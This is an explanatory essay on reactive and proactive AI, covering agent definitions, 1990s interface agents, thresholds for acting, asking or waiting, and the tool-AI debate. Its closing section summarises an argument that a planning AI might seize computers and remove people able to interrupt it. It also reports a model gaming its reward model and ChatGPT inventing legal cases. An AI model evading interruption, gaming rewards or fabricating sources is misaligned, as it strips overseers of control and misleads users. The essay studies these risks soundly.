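# Reactive and Proactive AI: From Answering Prompts to Retrieval, Tool Use and Self-Started Work

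## What reactive and proactive mean

A reactive AI system starts work only when a user asks it to, whereas a proactive system infers a need and starts work on it without a request for that work. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI research and most deployed products were still reactive in September 2026. Companies now market proactive systems, though. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI advertises its personal agents, called dots, as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask".

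"Reactive" meant something quite different in the 1990s from what it means today, and people use "proactive" for anything from a calendar reminder to a program that works all night on a task someone gave it.

### One invoice, four systems

Take a freelance translator who finished a job in March. The client has not paid, because the invoice never went out.

In the simplest case, the translator asks a chat model how to write an invoice. The chat model is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction. It has two sources to draw on: its training data, which ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Here the context window holds the translator's question and the conversation so far. These sources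 are enough for a decent template, but they don't include the client's address or the agreed fee, so the translator fills those in.

A second system adds retrieval, in which software fetches outside text, here the client's record and the contract, and places it in the context window before or while the model answers. The model is the same as before, but it has more relevant text to work from, so the draft now has the right name and fee. The translator still has to send the draft.

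The third system can send the invoice. The translator types an instruction to bill the client for the March job, and the model responds with tool calls. A tool call is a structured text request for the surrounding software to run a function and return the result. One call fetches the contract, another fills in the invoice, another emails it, and the last updates the accounts. A model working this way is an agent. It runs in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until the task ends. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool calls, keeps the agent's memory, wakes it and enforces its permissions.

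The fourth system is the same agent with the same tools, but the translator has typed nothing about an invoice. Every morning at seven, the harness starts the model with a general instruction to check the calendar, mail and accounts for anything that needs attention. The model finds a delivered job with no matching invoice, drafts one, and either sends it or asks the translator first. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported a similar case, in which one tester's dot spotted an article the tester had forgotten to bill for and sent the invoice after getting approval.

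A language model runs only when software gives it text, and it stops when its output is finished. Proactivity is therefore a property of the whole system, including the harness. Oh and colleagues list what a harness must do for proactive work beyond its usual functions: keep track of pending tasks and partial results while the user is away, schedule the extra computing around the user's own jobs, and control whether a result stays in preparation, goes to the user for review or takes effect.

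### Four separate questions

These four systems differ in who starts the work, where the information comes from, what the system can change, and how long it continues once it has started (its persistence). These differences don't reduce to a single scale of increasing autonomy.

| System | Who starts the work | Where the information comes from | What it can change | How long it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
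| Chat model | User | Training data and the conversation | Nothing outside the chat | One reply |
| Chat model with retrieval | User | The same, plus client records | Nothing outside the chat | One reply |
| Agent told to send the invoice | User | The same, plus client records | Email and accounts | Until the invoice has gone out |
| Agent that finds the invoice missing | System | The same, plus client records | Email and accounts | Until the invoice has gone out |

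Adding retrieval to the chat model changes only the information column. The agent that finds the gap differs from the agent that follows an order only in who starts the work. The middle step, from the chat model with retrieval to the agent that follows an order, changes two columns, because a system that can act on the world usually needs several actions to finish a task and so runs for longer. This is probably part of why people treat the separate questions as one.

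Other combinations exist in shipping products. Dots have a background mode that looks for useful updates before the user asks for anything. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* explains that a dot in this mode can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. The dot therefore starts its own work but can change almost nothing. The agent that the translator ordered to send an invoice can change much more, even though it doesn't start work on its own.

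Persistence causes the most confusion about what counts as proactive. *SWE-agent*, a program that works through reported faults in a code repository, can take many steps without human input, and *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) classifies it as proactive because it pursues a goal autonomously. That usage leaves out who chose the goal. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) defines autonomy as the ability to act without supervision, and proactivity as deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. By these definitions, *SWE-agent* is highly autonomous but entirely reactive, because someone gave it the fault to fix. A system can also be proactive with little autonomy, for example by offering unrequested advice without ever changing a file.

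When a system does unrequested work, it matters both what the system can change and how far it goes before a human looks. Oh and colleagues call the latter intervention depth and give it three levels. A system may prepare, gathering material without presenting it; suggest, presenting something for review; or execute, acting without further confirmation. The agent that finds the missing invoice could stop at any of these levels.

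Retrieval and tool use do not make a system proactive. The third system has both and still waits for an order. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states that complex planning, long-term memory, continuous sensing and tool use are not necessary for proactivity, although they improve a system's understanding of a situation or expand what it can do about it. That help matters a great deal in practice, since the fourth system could not find out that an invoice was missing without a way to read the calendar and the accounts.

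### When "reactive" was praise

The standard definition of a software agent dates from 1995, long before language models of this kind. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, proposed what they called a weak notion of agency, with four properties:

- Autonomy: the agent operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
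- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it goes beyond responding to the environment and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

Reactivity is on that list of things an agent should have because of the failures of earlier AI. Planning programs of the 1970s and early 1980s worked out each course of action from first principles by searching through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the complexity of the task. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) explain in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* that such a program can be guaranteed to find the best decision for the moment it started computing, but may deliver it too late to be useful.

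Rodney Brooks went to the other extreme and built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensor input to action without symbolic reasoning. Researchers called these machines reactive too. They responded quickly, but Jennings and colleagues point out that they used only local information to choose actions, which made their view inherently short-term, and that it was hard to see how they could learn from experience. By the early 1990s many researchers were building hybrids that combined reactivity and pro-activeness, with a fast reactive layer at the bottom and more deliberate reasoning above it.

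The modern sense of "reactive" nearly reverses the 1995 one. Oh and colleagues call work reactive when it begins with a user request. A plain chat model fits that description perfectly, but it has almost no reactivity in the 1995 sense, because it perceives nothing between messages and so has no changes to respond to. The agent that finds the missing invoice has plenty, because it has to detect the state of the accounts and respond while the information is still useful.

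The older pair of terms can also be hard to tell apart. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that reactivity and pro-activeness do not separate as cleanly as people assume in an agent fully embedded in its environment. In the invoice example, the agent both responded to a gap in the accounts and took the initiative in getting the translator paid. The modern distinction avoids this problem because it depends on whether a person made a request, which is a fact outside the agent.

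### Defining proactivity

Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour intended to address gaps in a user's needs, opportunities or problems, "without an explicit request". Their definition combines the goal-directed initiative of Wooldridge and Jennings with the anticipation of user needs from research on personal assistants. The second part adds the user, who is absent from the 1995 definition of pro-activeness as a relation between an agent and its goals. *SWE-agent* working on an assigned fault is therefore proactive under the 1995 definition but not under the 2026 one.

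Not everyone would stop there. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that designers and researchers often label simple reminders and recommendations proactive. They point to organisational psychology, where proactive behaviour is self-initiated, looks to the future and aims to change something. The most exacting version comes from Tang and colleagues, who define a proactive intervention relative to the current instruction. It has to meet four conditions:

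1. The system introduces something that the instruction does not already entail, such as a new opportunity, a time to act, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to an outside action.
2. It has a real alternative, which may be staying silent.
3. It chooses on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the environment and the consequences.
4. Its objective includes a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves a shared task.

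Choosing the wording, the search path or the implementation details of requested work does not count.

Some awkward cases show what these definitions commit one to.

The oldest is *xbiff*, a small Unix program that watches a user's incoming mail and displays an icon when something new arrives. It runs unattended and alerts the user without being prompted. Jennings and colleagues use it, along with the thermostat, as an example of a system that sits in an environment and acts autonomously but is not an agent, because it cannot act flexibly. It also fails the modern test, because it only announces new mail, as the user set it up to do, so every alert is work the user requested in advance.

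Judged by who asked for it, a daily digest is reactive, even when a capable language model writes it. If the translator schedules a summary of the day's mail for seven o'clock, that one request covers every later morning. Bui and Evangelopoulos place such systems on a middle level, "scheduled", between reactive and situation-aware, because they may filter, rank or summarise but do not learn when it is worth interrupting a particular person. That category is useful for comparing products. If the same morning run also drafts a payment reminder that nobody mentioned, only that draft is proactive.

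Researchers disagree about whether to include clarifying questions in proactive AI. Tang and colleagues count a question as proactive when the system could have acted on an assumption instead and asking changes what it does next, but not when a fixed procedure requires the question. Oh and colleagues exclude the clarification of ambiguous requests as a separate research area. Under the broader definition, a chat model would count as proactive while it asks which of two addresses to put on an invoice the user requested. It seems better to call that mixed initiative, an arrangement in which either the user or the system may take the next step, in this case within work the user ordered. A question that raises new work, such as "You never billed for the March job, should I?", is a proactive suggestion.

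An agent may also do more than it was told. Oh and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is fixing a parsing error at the user's request, finds a separate defect in the same pipeline and repairs that too. They class the extra repair as proactive help within the current task, triggered by the user. That looks right, given the condition about what an instruction entails. If the first repair had required the second, the second would have been an implementation detail, but the defect was separate and nobody had asked the agent to fix it. Likewise, an agent told to bill for March may look up the tax rate as part of the job, but if it also chases an overdue payment from February, it has begun something new. A single run can therefore contain both requested and unrequested work, so the labels fit pieces of work better than whole products.

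### The objection that everything has a trigger

Every program runs because something triggers it, such as a keystroke, an arriving message or a clock. For example, a clock started the fourth invoice system at seven in the morning. One might conclude that no software starts itself and that the distinction between reactive and proactive AI is marketing.

An agent does run only when something triggers it. Oh and colleagues sort triggers into user requests, outside events and the agent's own review of the situation, and even that review happens only because a harness let the agent run. A trigger explains why the computation happened at that moment, but it doesn't necessarily determine what the work will be. Whether the work is reactive or proactive depends on whether anyone asked for that piece of work. The user had already fixed both the time and the content of the scheduled digest. The seven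 o'clock trigger contained no information about the missing March invoice, so the system had to find the job, judge that it mattered and choose between drafting, sending and leaving it alone.

A stronger form of the objection is that the translator did ask, by switching on the assistant and telling it to look for anything that needs attention. Described generally enough, there is always a request, but requests differ in how much they specify. "Remind any client who is thirty days late" determines every reminder in advance, while "Look after my business" specifies almost nothing, so the system largely chooses what to do. "Keep on top of my invoices" falls somewhere between, and no available definition draws a sharp line between the actions it requests and those the system starts itself. A translator who gave that instruction would probably expect to find a draft of the missing March invoice,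 but might be astonished to find that the agent had also written to the client's finance director threatening legal action.

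## Assistants that took the initiative before language models, 1994–2007

A program that manages someone's mail or calendar without specific instructions has to guess what that person wants and decide whether the guess is good enough to act on. Researchers worked on both problems through the 1990s. Their programs could track mouse clicks, sort mail and fill in appointment forms, but could not compose a letter.

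### Interface agents

Most programs in 1994 relied on direct manipulation, in which people point at, click and drag things on a screen. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, published that year and quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory objected that this style makes the user start every task and monitor every event. She expected it to fail as more untrained people went online.

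Pattie Maes proposed interface agents, programs that actively help people with computer tasks. The survey *Interface agents* quotes her description of a process in which people and programs "both initiate communication, monitor events and perform tasks". This arrangement, called mixed initiative, allows programs to work proactively.

These agents had to learn their users' habits from scratch. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes, 1993) described an agent that watched and imitated the user, accepted correction when it made a mistake, and trained on hypothetical examples that the user supplied. According to lecture notes from Brandeis University, an agent could also ask other agents for advice. One of Maes's examples, an email agent, learned to prioritise, delete, forward, sort and archive messages. The method suited only repetitive work, since an agent cannot imitate something the user has done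 only once.

A new agent has seen few examples, so it shouldn't do much. *Criteria for Building Interface Agents*, a set of course notes from 1995, describes how the user can control this by setting two confidence levels, the tell-me threshold and the do-it threshold. The agent makes a suggestion when its confidence in a prediction passes the first, and acts on its own when that confidence passes the second. Confidence grows with experience, so the agent takes on more work as the user learns whether to trust it.

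A confidence score doesn't measure how much damage a mistake would do, so the user has to allow for that when choosing the thresholds. An agent that is 90% sure a message is junk can reasonably move it to another folder, but 90% may not be enough to justify deleting it permanently.

### Shneiderman against Maes

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 and thought the approach could be developed much further. He and Maes debated the matter publicly twice in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

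Shneiderman wanted software to show people far more information at once and let them explore it. His laboratory had plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders, with age along one axis and the number of days until a decision on a treatment plan along the other. The rules allowed 25 days, but many decisions had taken much longer. The researchers took some strange rows of dots for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found a group of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge. Shneiderman argued that nobody could easily program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

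Shneiderman cared even more about responsibility. He argued that people who can understand and predict a system will take responsibility for what they do with it, whereas talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages them to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators caused. His own autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent, gave him an example at the second debate. Someone in the room was taking pictures with it, and most came out blurred because it had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

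Maes answered that some tasks are not worth doing yourself, no matter how good the interface is. She would not fix her own car engine even if it had a perfect interface. She added that the web was too large, disordered and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen. Her software agents differed from ordinary programs in four ways: they had information about the individual user's habits and interests, used it to take the initiative, kept running while the user did other things, and adapted as the user's interests changed. Unlike pro-activeness in the 1995 definition, this kind of initiative depends on information about a particular user.

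Several of her group's programs were proactive in the modern sense. Letizia watched a person browse the web, collected keywords from the pages, and looked ahead through the links for pages the person might like. The Remembrance Agent brought up earlier messages from the sender of whatever email was open, which could reveal that the user had never replied. Maes presented Kasbah alongside these programs, but it was reactive. Its agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell one to sell a CD for $12, go no lower than $9, and finish within two months. The agent then negotiated alone for weeks, which made it persistent and fairly autonomous, but it was still carrying out a sale the student had ordered.

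Maes and Shneiderman came closer to agreement than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that agents complement a good interface and that users must be able to understand an agent and take back control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms as long as they were hidden beneath a predictable interface, like the controls that adjust a car engine when the driver presses the pedal. Maes attributed part of their remaining disagreement to the fact that he designed mostly for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for casual users dealing with the web.

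In response to a question about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said she had chosen applications where errors do little harm, such as suggesting a web page nobody wants, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency. So neither was defending agents that act on a guess when a mistake could do serious harm. Even Kasbah could lose its owner only a few dollars. The debate did not settle which approach works better for ordinary tasks, and Shneiderman ended by asking for studies of real users doing real work.

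### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had already studied a question that bears on Shneiderman's doubts: how well anyone can work out what a person needs by watching the screen. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the study. The researchers gave volunteers tasks in the Excel spreadsheet program and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and offer advice. The advice actually came from a human expert in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen but did not know the tasks.

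The experts could often identify what the volunteers were trying to do, but they found this difficult and were usually unsure. Although the volunteers knew the system was experimental, they read its suggestions carefully and often took them seriously. When a suggestion did not fit what a volunteer was trying to do, the volunteer often tried the features it mentioned anyway. The expert took this as confirmation of the mistaken guess and sent more advice based on it. With practice, the experts offered less advice, broke it into small steps and began it with conditions of the form "if you are trying to do x".

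That loop is a problem for any assistant that learns from its user's reactions. When a user follows a suggestion, this can look like evidence that the assistant guessed correctly, even when the suggestion caused the behaviour.

Horvitz and colleagues then built a program to do the experts' job. It looked for signs that someone needed help, such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action, or stopping suddenly after a burst of activity. Each sign is weak evidence alone, since someone may pause because they need help or because they are distracted. The program therefore used a Bayesian network, a model that represents how likely each sign is under each possible cause and uses the observed signs to calculate how probable each cause is. A pause after a search through the menus raises the probability that the person is stuck more than a pause alone would. The program gave older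 evidence less weight, and for some signs the experts specified a half-life measured in actions.

The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It continuously estimated what help the user might need and how likely the user was to want any help at that moment. If that likelihood passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with suggestions and a "volume control" for changing the threshold. In one demonstration, this happened after the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed, and it did not reappear until the program's list of likely topics had changed.

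Microsoft released the Office Assistant in January 1997 as part of Office 97. It was an animated character, best known as the paper clip that people came to call Clippy, and many users found it irritating. Horvitz and colleagues describe it as a descendant of Lumière, but the product left out much of the research:

- It covered thousands of possible goals in each application, but with much shallower models.
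- It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not reason about the user's skill.
- It considered only a few simple, recent actions, and did not combine them with the words of a typed question.
- It did not use the estimate of whether the user wanted help to decide when to interrupt. The Bayesian inference ran for the user only on request.

The part of the Office assistant that reasoned about a user's needs was reactive, but Clippy's uninvited tips came from a relatively simple rule-based system that the Office team added, as Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, a page on his website. When his group heard the plan, it worried that the tips would distract people. It hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to step in, and would use windows that users did not have to dismiss.

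This account comes from researchers whose design the product team had rejected, and they report no trial showing that Lumière's interruptions bothered people less than those triggered by the rules. Horvitz notes that Microsoft ran usability studies on the Assistant, and more than 25,000 hours of them on Office 97 as a whole. Better inference would probably have helped, but Lumière's own study gives some reason for caution, because human experts watching the same screens also misled people.

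### LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presented Horvitz's next system, LookOut, which had a much narrower job. This add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program, was designed to detect when an email called for an appointment and help set one up.

1. The user opens a message, and LookOut reads its header, subject and body.
2. A text classifier estimates *p*, the probability that the user will want to schedule something or look at the calendar. Horvitz initially trained the version in the paper on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to the calendar and half not.
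3. LookOut compares *p* with two thresholds. Below the lower one it does nothing, between them it asks the user, and above the upper one it goes ahead.
4. It gives the user time to read before stepping in. Horvitz's measurements showed that people wanted longer with longer messages, up to a point where the delay levelled off.
5. If it goes ahead, or the user says yes, it searches the text for a date and time, counting from the day the sender wrote. "Tomorrow" in yesterday's message means today.
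6. It opens an appointment form with its guesses filled in, for the user to correct and save. If it can't find a definite time, it shows the most relevant day, week or month instead.

LookOut also kept learning. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program stored that message as another example of a relevant one.

In one mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away". The character waited longer for a reply when *p* was higher or when it heard the user say "hmmm". If the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

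Horvitz called the three options action, dialog and inaction. The labels act, ask and wait come from *AI as Design Material*, a set of university lecture slides in which Bilge Mutlu still presents the paper as the foundation for proactive systems, although LookOut never shipped. Even when LookOut acted, it only filled in a form, and the user decided whether to save it. In the terms of Oh and colleagues, its intervention depth reached only a suggestion. Like Maes, Horvitz had picked a task where a wrong guess wasted a few seconds.

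### Deriving the thresholds

LookOut's thresholds come from decision theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected utility: the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. Leaving out questions for the moment, there are four outcomes, because the system either acts or waits and the user either wants the help or doesn't. Each gets a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utilities of acting and waiting are

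$$EU(\text{act}) = p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$EU(\text{wait}) = p \cdot u(\text{wait, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{wait, unwanted})$$

Plotted against *p*, these are two straight lines. Acting gets better as *p* rises, and the lines cross at the threshold. To find it, let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and let *C* be the cost of acting when the user doesn't, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Setting the two expected utilities equal gives *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, and so

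$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If both *B* and *C* are positive, the system should act when *p* is above *p\** and wait when it is below. The threshold *p\** depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.5, and if it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9.

The following values are illustrative and do not come from LookOut.

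| | Help wanted | Help unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.4 |
| Wait | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Waiting when the user wanted help scores 0.7 because the user can still open the calendar by hand. Acting therefore gains 0.3 if the user wants help and loses 0.6 if not, so it is better than waiting when *p*, the probability that the user wants help, is above 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67.

Asking adds a third line. Asking someone who wants the appointment is slightly worse than just making it, so its utility is 0.9, and asking someone who doesn't is a small nuisance, so its utility is 0.85. The three expected utilities are then 0.4 + 0.6*p* for acting, 1 − 0.3*p* for waiting and 0.85 + 0.05*p* for asking. Asking becomes better than waiting at *p* = 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43, and acting becomes better than asking at *p* = 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. The system should therefore wait below the first threshold,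 act above the second and ask in between. The old threshold of 0.67 no longer matters, because acting and waiting are each worth 0.80 there and asking is worth 0.88.

If the action is irreversible, such as emailing an invoice to a client instead of filling in a form, u(act, unwanted) can be set to 0, and the expected utility of acting becomes *p*. The threshold for acting rather than waiting rises from 0.67 to 1 / 1.3, or 0.77, and the threshold for acting rather than asking rises from 0.82 to 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89. The threshold for asking rather than waiting stays at 0.43, because neither option involves the action. The system therefore asks in many of the cases where it would otherwise have acted.

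The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz observes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating hard on another task, and less on a larger screen, where the appointment form covers less of the user's work. The threshold for acting is therefore higher in the first case and lower in the second. It is also lower when the user is in a hurry, because going without wanted help is then worse. If waiting when the user wants help scored 0 in the example instead of 0.7, acting would be better than waiting from *p* = 0.38.

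Mutlu's slides describe the Apple Watch's threshold for fall detection, which can call the emergency services, as high. That seems odd, because by Horvitz's formula it should be low, since an embarrassing call does little harm compared with leaving an injured person on the floor. A low threshold for stepping in is workable partly because the watch first asks whether the wearer is all right and calls only after 60 seconds, and silence after a suspected fall is further evidence that something is wrong.

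A question can also be too disruptive to be worth asking. Suppose the user is giving a presentation, so that a question scores only 0.8 if help is wanted and 0.6 if it isn't, while the original values for acting and waiting stay the same. At *p* = 0.67, asking is worth 0.73 while acting and waiting are each worth 0.80, and asking is not the best choice at any other value of *p* either.

### What the model leaves out

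The arithmetic is simple once someone has supplied the utilities, but the model includes no method for choosing them. LookOut had default utilities, and it let users enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold involves the same judgement as entering utilities, though it looks easier. A threshold of 0.67 for acting over waiting implies that an unwanted appointment form does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, and few people would know whether they believed that.

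Horvitz's later work faced the same difficulty. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) described the Notification Platform, which decided whether, when and on which device to alert someone to a message. It estimated the user's attention from their calendar, computer activity, room sound and head position. It then subtracted the cost of disruption from the value of receiving the message now instead of later, and expressed the result in dollars. The costs still came from preset defaults that users adjusted with sliders, though the team was working on ways to learn them from data.

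LookOut also considers only one goal, scheduling, and its designers decided in advance what help to offer. Lumière's Excel prototype considered about 40 problems the user might have. In principle, the same calculation can handle this by adding up the value of each action over every possible goal. But with 40 possible needs and 40 kinds of help, designers would have to assign utilities to 1,600 combinations, plus more for asking the user or waiting. Help is also harder to target when the probability is spread over several goals. If three goals are each 30% likely, help aimed at any one of them will probably be wrong, even though there is a 90% chance that the user wants one of the three. Such a system also gives no probability to needs the designers didn't list.

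Finally, the basic model evaluates each message separately, but interruptions add up. In the worked example, when *p* is 0.5, asking is worth 0.875 and waiting 0.85, so the system should ask, but the advantage is only 0.025. If a morning of earlier questions has made the next one 0.03 more annoying, the system should wait, but a system that evaluates each email separately will keep asking. Lumière partly addressed this by not repeating an offer the user had ignored. The Notification Platform team also worked on a method called bounded deferral, in which a device holds a message until a good moment but delivers it before a deadline. This improves the timing of interruptions but doesn't limit their number.

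### Deciding what to do as well as when

By 2007, researchers wanted assistants that could help with a person's work in general. In *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (2007), Myers and Yorke-Smith argued that such an assistant should anticipate its user's needs, opportunities and problems and act on its own initiative to address them. Oh and colleagues use the same three categories in their 2026 definition of proactivity.

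Myers and Yorke-Smith based their design on the belief–desire–intention model, in which an agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it would like to bring about and what it has committed to doing. Above this they added a second layer that reasons about the agent's own choices. This layer identifies actions that might help the user and determines when it would be appropriate to carry them out.

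Horvitz's thresholds address the second job. An assistant might correctly detect that a report is late and still do better to wait until its user leaves a meeting before offering to help. LookOut didn't have to do the first job, because its designers had already decided that it would help with scheduling. A general assistant has to find the late report and work out that a draft or a reminder might help before it can compare the value of acting, asking and waiting.

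## Language models that only answered, and the case for keeping AI that way

An assistant that can help with almost anything needs broad knowledge of what people do and write. Language models had much of that knowledge by 2020, but those early models did nothing until someone typed a request.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which could translate, answer trivia questions and write news stories, all by continuing whatever text it received. It had 175 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve a model's predictions. Training ended before anyone used the model, so nothing people typed changed the weights. Its context window held 2,048 tokens, the pieces of words it read and wrote, or roughly 1,400 words of English.

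GPT-3 could still learn from the text in its prompt. Brown and colleagues told it that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, and it produced a sentence about getting one from an uncle and playing it at home. But the definition existed only in the context window, so anyone who wanted to use the word in a new session had to define it again.

OpenAI's first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, seemed to remember a conversation because the software sent the model the earlier messages along with each new one. A new conversation started without those messages. The model had no clock and did not run between messages, so it could not detect that a deadline had passed. It also could not search the web, open the user's calendar or send an email.

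### Training a model to answer the request

GPT-3 often continued a text in a way the user did not want. When Brown and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions:

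1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a learning algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

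The reward model turns the scores of two answers, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, into a probability that a contractor would prefer answer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. In the third step, the researchers also penalised InstructGPT for moving too far from the model they had trained on the contractors' own answers. Without this penalty, a model can learn to produce odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

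Each round of that third step started with one prompt, followed by one answer and one reward. The reward did not depend on anything that happened after the answer. The training could therefore reward a model for clearly explaining how to write an invoice, but not for noticing that an invoice had never been sent.

It did make the model much better at answering. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion weights. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, using conversations.

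### Stale facts, invented sources and bad sums

In one test, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a real headline, "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", with its subheading and three earlier articles as examples of the style. The agreement dated from January 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. The generated article said the dissenters would form a new denomination "by 2020", as if that year were still in the future. It also attributed quotations about the split to The Washington Post, though GPT-3 could not look anything up. It stated that about 10% of members had left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church actually merged with the Methodists that year to create the United Methodist Church.

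Even so, only 12% of people's judgements about the article correctly identified it as machine-written. Across all 25 articles GPT-3 wrote for the main test, people were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Training on human rankings made models invent information less often but did not stop it. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT added made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. A model without retrieval cannot look up the case, so it can only answer by generating another piece of probable text.

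Language models failed at arithmetic for a different reason. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit and about a tenth of five-digit. It solved 29% of two-digit multiplications. It had not just memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and its mistakes included failing to carry a 1. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models, partly attributes their errors to the way they split long numbers into unpredictable pieces. They also did better with numbers that appear often in text, so 12345678 + 87654321 was easier than its length suggests. Later models do far better, partly because they can use a calculator or run code.

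### Tool AI and oracles

OpenAI built and trained GPT-3 and ChatGPT in ways that limited them to answering prompts. Some people had already argued for limiting AI this way on purpose, mostly with much more capable systems in mind.

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known version of the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to learn how to give a superhumanly intelligent AI goals that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI had a more than 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the theory behind its goals. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this one would allow no second attempt.

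His alternative was what he called a tool, such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose between these two designs, because most software calculates first and executes afterwards. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what it would collect and why, and people could drop some of their reviews once these had proved unnecessary.

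Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided advanced AI into several types. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts independently to pursue aims that may be long-term. A genie is therefore reactive even though it can act on the world. Karnofsky's distinction is about what a system can change, not who starts the work, so a tool could be proactive, much like the read-only background mode of OpenAI's dots.

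The case for tools and oracles depends on three premises: a system that only advises leaves the decision to people, people can check its advice, and such systems will be useful enough for people to choose them over agents.

### Does advice leave the decision to people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, had argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a system cannot answer hard questions without goals, and that the goal of answering well leads to subgoals such as gathering information and improving the system's own code. Bostrom raised a similar worry about tools in a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Software that plans its own search for a solution might find that the best plan begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. If it could carry out that plan, it would act before anyone saw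 an answer.

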